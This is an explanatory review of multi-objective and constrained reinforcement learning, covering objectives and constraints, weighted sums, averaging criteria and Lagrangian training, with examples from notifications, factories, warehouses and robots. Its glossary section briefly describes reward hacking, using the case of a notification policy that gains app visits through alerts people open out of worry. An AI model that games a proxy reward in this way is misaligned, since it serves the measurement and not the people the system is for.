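# Reinforcement learning with several objectives in marketing, manufacturing and robotics: constraints, feedback and safety risks

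## What reinforcement learning does, and when a working system needs it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to act from the results of its own actions. Its designers supply a number after each action, higher for better results, rather than the right answer for each situation. A training procedure then adjusts the program to increase the total of these numbers over time. The theory dates from the 1950s, and neural networks made it practical for much larger problems in the 2010s. Companies and laboratories now use it, or try to, for app notifications, advertising bids, factory schedules, cooling plants and walking robots. In all of these settings, the program must serve several aims at once, and some of them are limits rather than goals, such as keeping a machine from overheating however much it produces.

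### The vocabulary, from one notification

Facebook, for example, used Horizon, its in-house reinforcement learning platform, to run a program that decided whether an app should send a notification to someone's phone. Facebook's engineers described Horizon in 2019, and Rawat (2026) explains it step by step in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

Each time a candidate notification comes up, the program observes a *state*: the hour, say, and how many notifications this person has already had today. It has two possible *actions*, send and drop. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action. Afterwards the system computes a *reward*, perhaps 1 if the person opens the app, and the state changes, because the person has now had one more notification. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards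 from now on, with later ones usually discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose that a notification tonight brings a visit worth 1, but annoys the person enough to lose 0.1 visits on every later day. If γ is 0.95 per day, the discounted losses add up to 1.9 and the program should not send the notification, but if γ is 0.5, they add up to only 0.1 and it should. As a rule of thumb, a policy's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Engineers at the Chinese shopping site Taobao chose 0.5 per day for ranking newly listed goods, a horizon of two days, and engineers at Meta chose 0.9998 per minute for advertising bids, a horizon of about three and a half days.

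For each candidate, Horizon's network estimated the return from sending it and the return from dropping it. The probability that the system sent it was one half when the two estimates were equal and rose as the estimate for sending increased relative to the estimate for dropping.

Besides app visits, the company wants people to have real exchanges with each other, and it does not want to send them too many messages. Horizon therefore stored a list of measured quantities for each decision (a *vector reward*) and combined them into one number only at training time, with a weight on each and a penalty for every message sent. An *objective* is a quantity that the designers want as large or as small as possible, while a *constraint* is a quantity that must stay within a stated limit, with no credit for doing better than the limit. In addition to the penalty in the reward, Facebook's system had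 something close to a constraint on message volume. A separate controller outside the policy moved the sending threshold up and down to keep total volume near that of the older system.

Objectives can conflict. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, and choosing weights for the objectives amounts to choosing among these policies. An app visit is only a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want, which may be that people find the app useful. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy gains reward in a way that fails to serve the designers' aim or harms it. For example, a notification policy rewarded for app visits could favour alerts that people open out of worry and close at once.

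### Four levels of use

Researchers use the term "real-world" loosely. A policy described this way may have run only in simulation. It may have been tested on a real machine, in a laboratory or testbed on which no customer or production line depends. It may have had a limited live test with real users or real production, for a set period or on a small share of the traffic, with the old system ready to take over. Or it may be in routine operation.

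Two surveys grade studies on their own scales. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) uses six grades for robots, from 0 to 5. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt, April 2026), a review of factory studies, uses four. Their grades correspond roughly to the levels above as follows.

| Level of use | What the policy's actions affect | Mayerhoff and Schmidt | Tang and colleagues |
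|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | A computer model or a replay of old records | 1 (invented data), 2 (real data) | 0 |
| Trial on a real system | A machine in a laboratory or testbed | 3 | 1–2, some of 3–4 |
| Limited live test | Some real users or production, for a time | no grade | some of 3–4 |
| Routine operation | The business or product itself | 4 | 5 |

The grades fit robots least well, because a research robot can earn a high grade by crossing varied outdoor terrain without any customer using it.

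A study that tests a policy only on recorded real data still belongs at the simulation level. A trading policy run against last year's order book, for example, moves no prices and loses no money. Rawat found few confirmed deployments partly because many papers labeled "real-world" contain only simulator results or such replays. In Rawat's survey, live tests against an existing system brought changes of a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while simulations and replays brought gains of tens of percent to more than a hundred. The systems and baselines differ, so this gap does not measure how much a given policy's results would worsen in deployment, but it is a good reason to check which level a reported percentage comes from.

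### Learning before launch and learning in service

A team can finish training before launch and deploy a frozen policy, whose internal numbers no longer change, or it can let the policy keep learning from its own work. The most mature walking robots use frozen policies. Tang and colleagues found that the best four-legged controllers learned in simulation and went onto the real machine unaltered, while most work on learning with the real robot had not got past limited laboratory conditions. A robot that learns on the job has to get up after it falls, which two-legged robots do poorly. Performance can also drop when training moves from the simulator to the robot, as happened with a widely used learning algorithm in an earlier study cited by *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026).

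Online services mostly fall somewhere in between. Facebook trained its first notification policy on the older system's logs, used it for part of the traffic, and retrained it every day on the new data. In the live comparison, the policy started out level with the older system and improved as its own decisions filled the logs. Meta's bidding team was more cautious and trained once, offline, on recorded campaigns. Rawat recounts that an under-trained bidder can lose millions of dollars within hours. Even the mild random variation in bids that the team needed for its training data reduced performance by about half a percent over two weeks. Such variation is a form of *exploration*, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best.

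With a frozen policy, the team deploys the same policy it tested, but that policy becomes outdated when users or machines change. A policy that keeps learning can adapt to these changes, but each update is in effect a new program that someone should test.

### When something simpler is enough

A team first has to decide whether it needs reinforcement learning. At least five older methods can run such a system, and each is the better choice in some situations.

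*Fixed rules*, such as sending at most three notifications a day and none after ten at night, are the cheapest option. Anyone can check them, and their behaviour is predictable, which matters a lot where one mistake is expensive. They can also be hard to beat. According to Rawat, a well-tuned rule that reorders up to a fixed stock level does better than off-the-shelf deep reinforcement learning on classic inventory problems.

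*Classical feedback control* usually means a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It measures the gap between a quantity and its target and corrects according to the gap's size, accumulated total and rate of change. Anything more complex is hard to justify for one quantity with one target and a quick response, such as a motor's speed. A PID controller does not plan ahead, and a single loop cannot balance several aims. Facebook's notification volume was held steady by a PID controller.

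*Model predictive control* uses an explicit model of the system to plan the best actions over a limited future period. It carries out the first action, then plans again at the next step. The calculation can account for delayed effects, actions that depend on one another and hard limits. It requires a good model and enough time to solve the problem at each step.

When a good model of the system is available, learning without one seems wasteful. Rawat simulated a producer who sets output each period and sees the price respond. Over 500 periods, a controller that knew the costs and the form of the demand curve, and had to estimate only two coefficients, fell about 5 units short of optimal performance. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method that starts with no model, fell 800 to 1,000 short. Rawat chose a small, smooth problem that favours built-in knowledge, so the ratio is no guide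 to a real plant, though one should expect a gap in the same direction. The evidence from small drones is more mixed. Tang and colleagues found that learned policies were more robust than PID control at hovering, but less precise than carefully designed optimisation-based controllers at flying through set points.

The usual argument for reinforcement learning is speed. A trained policy produces a decision almost at once, while an optimiser has to start again whenever a machine breaks down. In one study that Mayerhoff and Schmidt reviewed, a learned system produced a factory plan in 84 seconds, while simulated annealing, a standard search method, took three hours. In another, the learned policy reached 98% of the quality of annealing in 2% of the time. That small loss of quality is worthwhile only when the decision is needed quickly. Mayerhoff and Schmidt similarly conclude that the near-term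 case for reinforcement learning is strongest in narrow control loops with frequent disturbances, where classical optimisation cannot finish before the decision is due.

*Supervised prediction with a threshold* uses past data to predict the chance that a person will open a notification, and sends it if that chance is above, say, 5%. A *bandit* chooses among several options, receives feedback only on the one it chose, and balances trying options against using the best so far. It suits a choice between two wordings of a message. Both methods treat each decision separately, so neither accounts for any effect today's message has on how the person reacts tomorrow.

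A team can partly check this in its own logs. Horizon included a tool that fitted a model of the next state and the reward to the recorded data. If nothing in the state helped to predict the next state, the problem was not sequential and a supervised score was enough. If no feature of the state both responded to the action and predicted the reward, a bandit was enough. Notifications justified reinforcement learning because much of their value came long after the decision to send, and the older supervised system could not capture it. The check is limited to what the logs cover. If the old system never sent two messages within an hour, a team cannot use its logs to estimate the effect of doing so.

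That leaves *reinforcement learning* with a fairly specific kind of problem, in which actions have delayed effects and change which later actions make sense, and nobody has a model accurate and fast enough to plan with. Rawat adds conditions drawn from systems that reached production: decisions recur in great numbers, logs record the probability of each action, mistakes are small and reversible, and there is an existing controller to fall back on. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, had earlier listed another advantage that matters mostly for robots, which is that reinforcement learning can work from raw signals such as camera images.

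A team rarely has to use one method for everything, so it is often more useful to ask which part of the system to learn. Meta's bidding system kept a bidding rule that the company already trusted and learned a couple of dozen of its parameters. Several of the walking robots put a learned policy on top of a conventional low-level controller.

### How much published work leaves the simulator

Mayerhoff and Schmidt graded 196 papers from 2018 to 2024 on production planning and control in factories. About 87% used simulations with invented data, and about 10% used simulations with real industrial data. About 3%, or roughly six papers, connected a policy to a physical testbed. None showed a policy controlling a live production system for a sustained period.

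That zero means only that the review's search found no examples. The review covers planning and scheduling, not the control of furnaces or chillers, and it stops at 2024. It acknowledges that its search terms may have missed papers and that there was no formal check of whether different readers would have selected the same ones. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) notes that an earlier review of multi-agent systems includes a production example from 2024. The paper's own manufacturing sample is nearly all simulation, and it describes that sample as too small for comparing deployment rates. For industrial energy systems, *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) also found very few studies of real deployment, one of them in a research factory. The broad finding that real deployment is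 rarely reported therefore still holds.

Robotics has no comparable figure, because the way the surveys choose their papers determines the result. Tang and colleagues set out to collect real-world successes, and found commercial four-legged robots from several companies whose makers say they use reinforcement learning, but very little in city driving beyond simulation and confined field tests. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts the "overwhelming majority" of driving studies in simulation, but it reviews work done in one driving simulator, so almost all of the studies it covers would be simulated.

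Deployments in marketing are the hardest to count. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) included only papers from 2020 to 2024 with an industry author and an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the new system and the rest get the old one. That left 272 papers, or 228 after advertising was excluded. These papers cover all kinds of recommenders, with no separate count for reinforcement learning. Because the survey required a live test, its count can't show how many projects never reached one, though it does mention that some papers written entirely by industry researchers had no live test. Rawat lists confirmed deployments, including YouTube's and Taobao's recommenders, Facebook's notifications, and bidding at Meta and Alibaba. Nearly all of them come from a few very large platforms and AI laboratories. Those firms have enough traffic to make a half-percent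 gain worthwhile, and they also publish. None of these counts include smaller companies that tried reinforcement learning and dropped it, or that use it but haven't said so publicly.

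## Stating the aims: what to maximise, what to limit, how to trade off

A team using reinforcement learning has to turn its aims into numbers before training can start. A common way to do this is trial and error. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir. An engineer sets a positive reward for power output, a negative one for when farmers go short of water, and a large penalty for a flood. The engineer then trains a policy, looks at what it does, and changes the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable.

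They recommend that the team instead start by collecting what it can about how people value different outcomes, and by deciding whether the policy may act at random. These determine whether the team needs one policy or several, and it picks an algorithm only after that. If there are several policies, it also needs a way for someone to choose among them.

### Whose aims they are, and which of them are limits

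It helps to write down who holds each aim. At the reservoir, farmers want water stored over the winter and released in the growing season, people on the shore want a steady lake level, and the towns downstream want no floods. An engineer who sets one penalty for floods and another for dry fields is deciding how much each group's interests count, often without asking them. Hayes and colleagues argue that on important matters, whoever is accountable for the decision, such as a government, should make it, not the engineers.

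The first list of objectives is rarely final. In another of the guide's examples, a traffic controller treats a city's pollution as a single objective. A map of the results then shows high pollution around a school, so the team splits the objective in two, one for the city and one for sensitive places.

Each aim then has to be either an objective or a constraint. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that a policy that breaks a constraint is worse than any policy that meets all of them, however well it does on everything else. A simple test is whether doing better than the limit is worth anything. If a bearing must stay below 90 degrees and 70 is no better than 80, the temperature is a constraint. If a cooler bearing also lasts longer, the team has a constraint on temperature and an objective for wear.

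A large penalty doesn't guarantee that a policy will stay within a risk limit. Suppose a flood carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and keeping the lake fuller adds a flood risk of one in 10,000 per day. The expected penalty is 0.1 points a day, so if the extra water adds 0.2 points a day, maximising the total score favours keeping the lake fuller. Some training methods automatically adjust the penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the policy meets the limit, but someone still has to state the limit.

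### Units and weights

The simplest way to combine the objectives is a weighted sum:

score = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Each V is the policy's expected return on one objective, and each w is a fixed weight. The right weight depends on the objective's units. If a team switches from measuring delay in minutes to seconds but keeps the same weight, delay counts sixty times as much.

Market prices sometimes supply the weights. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that produces several minerals. The returns are in kilos, the weights are prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is revenue. When every objective is something that people buy and sell, a weighted sum is usually the right choice. It is much harder to say how many minutes of delay at a junction one point on a ten-point safety scale is worth, because no market trades one for the other and somebody has to judge the weight.

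Adjusting weights is also a poor way to control outcomes. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power output won't generally double the output. Changing a weight may have no effect, or it may make training produce a quite different policy.

Still, there is a good case for the weighted sum, and it is mainly technical. The weighted sum of several totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so a team can combine the objectives into one reward at every step and use any standard training algorithm. The best policy then needs no randomness or memory of past rewards, and one training run is enough. The approach also has support from Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the more general claim that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express any goal. The results are often acceptable too. In one study of a wet clutch, a single reward that captured both speed and smoothness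 produced a controller that worked.

Hayes and colleagues reply with a second study of the same clutch, which compared policies produced by several ways of combining the two aims and found some that were better than the original. Tuning by hand covers only a few combinations and stops at the first acceptable one, which may be far from the best. They raise four further objections. First, engineers end up making other people's decisions. Second, a single number explains very little. If a household robot breaks a vase, its combined value estimate shows only that swerving would have scored 3.45 lower. Separate estimates might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then dispute either the estimate or the trade-off. Third, people change their minds, and a system trained on a single reward must then be retrained. Fourth,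 some preferences can't be expressed by any set of weights.

Most of these objections are to choosing the weights early and discarding the separate measurements. A team can avoid that and still use a weighted sum, as Facebook did with Horizon. But the last objection applies to every weighted sum, however carefully the team chooses the weights.

### A policy that no weights select

Suppose a factory has two customers, A and B, and three possible scheduling policies. The first fills ten of A's orders a day and none of B's, written (10, 0). The second achieves (4, 4) and the third (0, 10). The owner wants to keep both customers, so prefers the second.

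If A's orders have a weight of w and B's have a weight of 1 − w, the two extreme policies score 10w and 10(1 − w). Whatever w is, at least one of these scores is 5 or more. The middle policy always scores 4, so no value of w makes it the best choice, even though it is on the Pareto front.

The owner's preference needs a *utility function*, a rule that turns the list of scores into one number for how good the outcome is. Here it could be the smaller of the two scores, which gives the middle policy 4 and the extremes 0. A utility function that isn't a weighted sum is called *non-linear*. Non-linear functions can also express thresholds, or gains that matter less as they add up. Such preferences seem to be common. Röpke's doctoral thesis, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), cites studies from 1977 to 2007 that found or used non-linear preferences among travellers and farmers, in health economics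 and in water management.

The failure of the weighted sum does not always matter, though. Röpke's thesis describes three settings for a traffic signal. The first gives 10 minutes of delay and a safety score of 9, the second 8 minutes and 7, and the third 9 minutes and 7.5. No weights select the third. But a signal that uses each of the first two settings half the time averages 9 minutes and a score of 8, which is safer than the third setting for the same delay. In the factory, a coin flip each morning between the two extremes fills (5, 5) orders on average, which is better than (4, 4). Whether the owner should want the coin flip depends on whether the average is what matters.

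### Averages or single runs

A utility function *scalarises* a list of returns, which means it turns the list into one number. A run is one execution of the policy from start to finish, such as one day at the factory. When results vary from run to run, there are two criteria for applying the function. One scalarises each run's returns and then averages the results, while the other averages the returns first and then scalarises them.

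Scalarised expected return (SER): u( E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] )

Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[ u( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) ]

Each r is now a list of rewards, one for each objective. E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and u is the utility function, which measures how good a result is. SER takes the average first and then applies u to it, while ESR applies u to each run and then takes the average. With the smaller score as the utility, the results for the factory are as follows.

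| Policy | Average orders filled | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Serve both | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Flip a coin each day | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin flip is best if the customers keep stock and care only about monthly totals, but it is worthless if each of them needs something every day, because every day one of them gets nothing. A team that uses a weighted sum never has to choose between the two criteria, because both always give the same result.

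SER suits an owner who is affected only by the combined result of many runs. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. SER also suits a firm that runs hundreds of similar pumps and pays for their upkeep out of one budget. ESR suits anyone who depends on a single result: a patient who has the treatment once, a customer waiting for one delivery, or a plant with one furnace that it can't replace. The same activity can call for either criterion. In the practical guide's example, a commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if early days make up for it, while a commuter who is fined for each late arrival needs to be on time every day.

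Most research has dealt with scalarised expected returns (SER), and Hayes and colleagues describe expected scalarised returns (ESR) as badly understudied in reinforcement learning. A team that picks a standard multi-objective algorithm may therefore optimise for SER without deciding to, which is risky if the system treats patients or runs a single machine.

Random choice may also be unacceptable for other reasons. Patients would object to a coin flip between medicines, and a town would object to a reservoir policy with a small chance of flooding it. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of the policies found by weighted sums are enough if randomness is allowed and only averages count. A fixed rota can sometimes replace random choice. For example, the factory could serve A and B on alternate days.

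Mertens and colleagues add a third criterion, which applies the utility function at every step and sums the results. It suits harm that happens at once, such as when one hard collision injures a passenger in a way that many gentle bumps, added together, do not. They argue that a single problem can need all three criteria. They test this on a small simulated example in which three workers share three toxic tasks for 30 days, and harm rises around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month.

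When training scored each day separately, the policy kept the workers on the tasks that matched their skills. By the paper's figures, the most skilled worker's exposure on the most toxic task is about 17.5 a day, which is safe for a day but adds up to 525 over the month. When training scored whole months, the policy rotated the workers to keep everyone's monthly exposure near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily level. Training on long-run averages protected the two experienced workers at the expense of the third, and combining all three criteria increased this imbalance.

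It is a toy problem, with three training runs per method, but simple arithmetic explains the result. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker can do the most toxic task on at most 21 days before going over 400, and anyone else who does it receives at least 28 in a day. No rota keeps everybody below both levels, so the optimiser's rota in effect determined who would be harmed. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection. If the employer had stated the doses as constraints for each worker, a feasibility check could have shown before any training that no such rota existed.

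### When the policy has to keep count

A non-linear utility also has a consequence that lasts after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates it with a two-step task. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the policy does. At the second step, the policy chooses which of the same two rewards to receive. The utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals and is applied to each run separately, so the criterion is ESR.

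The right choice at the second step is whichever reward is still missing. A policy that has the first reward as an input can always choose it, so every run ends at (4, 4) with a utility of 4. A policy that has only the current state as input chooses wrongly half the time, because the state at the second step is the same whichever reward came first. The runs with a wrong choice end at (8, 0) or (0, 8) with a utility of 0, so the mean utility is 2.

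Roijers and colleagues had a similar example in 2013, and researchers have long had a standard solution. They give the policy an *augmented state*, which consists of the ordinary state and the discounted sum of the rewards so far in the run:

augmented state at step t = ( sₜ , r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ )

Vamplew and Foale point out that a frozen policy with an augmented state still needs the reward at every step after launch, because the running total is one of its inputs. Whatever measured the reward in training must therefore stay in place, unlike with a frozen policy trained on a single reward, which no longer needs the reward after launch.

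This is usually a small matter for an online service, which records clicks and sales anyway. The notification policy described earlier already had the day's message count, a running total of one of its costs, in its state. It is harder for robots. Laboratories have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle liquids from camera input, adding thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment or accelerometers only to compute the reward. A team would normally leave that added equipment in the laboratory. Training in a simulator can raise the same problem, since the reward may depend on internal variables that no sensor on the real machine measures. If a reward sensor fails in service, the policy loses an input even though its other sensors still work.

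Vamplew and Foale's remedy is a learned *reward model*, which predicts the reward from the state, the action and the next state. It should be fairly easy to build, because the training data contain the true rewards. But it can only predict an average. For the first step of the example it predicts (2, 2), which doesn't show which reward is missing. A total of (2, 2) also never occurred in the training of a policy that used true rewards, and in any case the policy is again wrong half the time, with a mean utility of 2.

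They therefore recommend training the policy with the model's predictions from the start if the true rewards won't be available later. To show the effect, they add a second, safe route that always brings (3, 3). A policy with access to the true rewards doesn't take the safe route, because it can get a utility of 4 on the first. Without the true rewards, the safe route is the best choice, and mean utility falls from 4 to 3.

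The loss of a quarter is specific to this example. The note contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be in a real plant or robot. There is no loss when the reward is fully determined by what the policy can observe, and some tasks don't need the running total at all, such as those with no randomness or with all the reward at the end. The criterion also matters. Under SER, a coin flip at the second step brings (4, 4) on average with no reward sensor, although Vamplew and Foale note that other tasks need the running total even under SER.

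### Strict priorities

People sometimes agree on which aim comes first but not on how much of it to give up for gains in another. With a strict priority order, they don't have to decide this. The second aim matters only when choosing between policies that are equal on the first, the third only when choosing between those equal on the first two, and so on.

Measured quantities are rarely exactly equal, so the first aim tends to decide everything. If the factory puts customer A first, it gets (10, 0), and B's orders never matter. Hayes and colleagues describe methods that add *slack*, the amount of the first aim that the team is willing to give up for the others. With a slack of 6 orders, the middle policy also qualifies, and it is chosen because it does better for B.

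The team still had to choose a number, but it is in A's orders per day, which a sales manager can probably judge more easily than a weight of 0.6. A constraint of at least four orders for A would have led to the same policy. When conditions change, the two methods can set different minimums, because slack is measured from the best achievable result. If the factory could fill 20 orders for A, a slack of 6 would mean a minimum of 14, while the constraint's minimum would still be four.

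### Leaving the choice until later

A team can also train several policies and let someone choose among them afterwards. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to choose between real alternatives than to set weights, which requires judging hypothetical trade-offs. For example, a committee may be unable to put a price on a view that a new railway line would spoil, but still be able to choose between two finished plans.

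Preparing several policies in advance also helps when the weights are known but keep changing. In the survey's example, a public transport system has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes every day. Planning the whole system again each morning would take too long, but the operator can prepare a set of policies that includes the best one for any price, then choose from it each day. On wind farms, generating more power puts more stress on the turbines, but engineers don't understand well enough how that stress turns into repair costs. Hayes and colleagues would therefore give the operators a range of policies, from those that favour power to those that spare the turbines.

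The simplest way to build such a set is to train a separate policy for each of many weightings. Röpke describes another approach, in which one network takes the weights as an extra input, so the user can change them later without retraining. Training over weightings alone will still miss policies like the factory's (4, 4). A team that needs such policies has to use a method that searches the whole Pareto front.

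The main drawback is that the set can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, as *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) explains. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis of the purchase of a single tank that had seventeen objectives. Michailidis and colleagues shorten the list by keeping only policies that share benefits fairly. Their rule sorts each policy's scores from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. A policy scoring (8, 0) has totals of 0 and 8, and one scoring (5, 3) has totals of 3 and 8, so the second replaces the first. In simulated transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam, their method outperformed common alternatives, particularly when there were many objectives.

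The rule makes sense only if all the scores measure the same kind of thing, such as the benefit to different districts. It would be meaningless for sales and machine wear. The rule also doesn't always favour the even split. The factory's (10, 0) has running totals of 0 and 10, against 4 and 8 for (4, 4). Each option is higher on one total, so the rule can't rank them and the owner still has to decide.

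With only a few policies, the owner can choose by comparing their scores. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues describe a method that asks the user to compare policies and fits a model of the user's utility to the answers. In both cases, the team has to test every policy that someone might later select, which is a good reason to keep the set small.

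## Training a policy to respect limits

Once a team has decided which of its aims are limits, it needs a training method that takes them into account. Most of these methods start from the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the tasks described so far: states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a cost at each step, such as one unit for each complaint or collision, and a limit on the total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as:

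maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) its expected return, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and d.

The definition discounts later costs in the same way as later rewards, so it can understate harm that comes late. If γ is 0.99, a collision 500 steps into a run counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. A policy can therefore meet the limit on discounted cost and still cause many collisions late in a long run.

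The most common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* combines the return and the cost in one score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the limit, which rises when the cost is over the limit and can fall when the policy is well within it. While λ is fixed, any standard algorithm can train the policy, using the original reward minus λ times the cost as the single reward.

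### The training loop

Training alternates between the policy and the price:

1. Improve the policy for a while at the current price.
2. Run the policy and measure its average total cost.
3. Set the new price to λ + α(measured cost − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size α sets how fast the price moves.
4. Repeat.

Researchers call this *primal-dual* training, after the mathematical names for the two things it adjusts. Suppose that a notification system has only two possible policies. "Send many" yields 10 visits and 6 complaints a day, "send few" yields 6 visits and 1 complaint, and the company allows 3 complaints. At a price of λ, the policies score 10 − 6λ and 6 − λ, leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both. The scores are equal at a price of 0.8. Below that, training returns "send many", and above it "send few". With a step size of 0.1 and a starting price of 0.65,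 the loop goes like this:

| Round | Price | Policy | Visits | Complaints | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | Send many | 10 | 6 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Send few | 6 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Send many | 10 | 6 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Send few | 6 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.85 | Send few | 6 | 1 | −0.20 |

After round 5 the price is back at 0.65 and the cycle repeats. Over the cycle, the system uses "send many" 40% of the time and averages 7.6 visits and exactly 3 complaints. No other mixture of the two does better within the limit. The price of 0.8 means that allowing one more complaint a day would bring 0.8 more visits.

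If the company wants to launch a single policy, the one it gets depends on the round in which training stops. "Send many" breaks the limit, and "send few" meets it but brings 1.6 fewer visits than the mixture. Adding a third policy, "send some", with 7 visits and 3 complaints, would not help. It would be the best single policy within the limit, but no Lagrange multiplier would select it, just as no weights selected the factory's (4, 4), because the Lagrangian is a weighted sum at any fixed multiplier.

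### Error cancellation in a warehouse

The company could launch the mixture itself and draw a policy from it each morning. It would then have twice the permitted complaints on 40% of days, and days with one complaint would offset them in the average. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, call this *error cancellation*. Their example is a system that must stay in a safe region with danger on both sides. If half of the policies take it left and half take it right, its average position is in the safe middle, even though every policy puts it in danger.

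The team, from Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, came across the problem while working on container storage. Amazon keeps goods in containers called totes. To free space, people or robots at stations move items out of partly filled "source" totes into "destination" totes. In the model, people can handle any item, but robots can handle only some. The policy goes through the storage slots one at a time and either skips a tote or sends it to a human or robot station, as a source or destination. It observes the contents of the tote, the queues at the stations and the mix of totes on the floor.

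The objective is the number of totes emptied per hour. The four constraints are a maximum number of large totes on the floor, a minimum ratio of source to destination totes, and a maximum load for each of the two kinds of station. In each round, deep Q-learning trains a policy using the current penalty weights for the constraints. Training runs for 30 simulated episodes of ten days each, with one decision per simulated minute. The loop then measures how far the policy is from each limit and updates the four weights, keeping their sum at or below 20,000.

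Sengupta and colleagues evaluated the method only in an abstract simulator that leaves out the physical details of handling. They compared one of the trained legal policies against random actions and against a policy trained without limits. A negative margin means that a limit was broken.

| | Legal policy | Random actions | Trained without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totes emptied per hour | 20.52 | 9.19 | 61.81 |
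| Margin on large totes | 362.62 | 359.15 | 370.62 |
| Margin on source-to-destination ratio | 10.81 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| Margin on human-station capacity | 83.21 | −32.99 | −563.23 |
| Margin on robot-station capacity | 258.23 | 571.01 | 743.68 |

The legal policy emptied a third as many totes as the unlimited one, which was fast largely because it overloaded the human stations. It's hard to tell whether 20.52 is a good result, because the comparison includes no hand-written rule of the kind a warehouse might already use, no carefully chosen fixed weights and no other constrained method.

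The figures also show how much error cancellation can matter. The legal policy meets every limit with room to spare, so the warehouse could use the unlimited policy on one run in eight and still meet all four limits on average. Throughput would rise to about 25.7 totes an hour, but whenever the warehouse used the unlimited policy, the people at the stations would have far more work than the limit allows. The study's mathematical problem permits this because its limits apply to the average over a mixture of policies.

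In practice, training often produced single policies that met all the limits at some point during the run. This happened consistently across 20 random seeds, although the theory doesn't guarantee it. A team can therefore save the policy from every round, test each one and launch the best one that meets the limits.

An appendix to the study proposes a more systematic way to extract one policy. It redefines the violation as the worst excess over any limit, or zero if there is none, so a policy gets no credit for staying below a limit. The method estimates the throughput and violation of each round's policy from repeated simulated runs, scores each policy as throughput minus the average penalty weight times the violation, and keeps the policy with the highest score. Sengupta and colleagues prove that the highest score is, with high probability, close to the best value the learner can secure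 in the redefined problem. The difference depends on the sampling error, how well training has converged, and a further gap that they expect to be small.

A policy with a high score can still break the limits. With a penalty of 0.8 per excess complaint, "send many" exceeds the limit by 3 complaints and scores 10 − 0.8 × 3 = 7.6, the same as the best mixture that stays within the limits. The experiments don't test the extraction method, so discarding every policy that fails a test seems safer. The paper also suggests training with somewhat tighter limits than the real ones, which makes the result more likely to meet the real limits.

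### What exactly the limit applies to

The standard definition limits the expected total cost, which is an average over runs. Other definitions are stricter. The table applies four kinds of limit to the notification company's morning draw, assuming that each daily total is exactly 6 or 1.

| The limit applies to | Requirement | Result of the morning draw |
|---|---|---|
| The average | Mean of at most 3 complaints a day | Met exactly |
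| Each run | No day with more than 3 complaints | Broken on 40% of days |
| Rare bad outcomes | Mean of at most 3 over the worst 10% of days | Broken, because that mean is 6 |
| Every moment | No hour with more than a stated number | Unknown from daily totals |

Choosing between a limit on the average and a limit on each run is like choosing between SER and ESR, because both choices depend on whether good runs can make up for bad ones. A pressure vessel needs a limit that holds at every moment. The usual measure for rare bad outcomes is *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs. *TRC* (2023) trains policies to keep this measure under a limit. It suits harms that nobody can rule out entirely but must not become severe or frequent.

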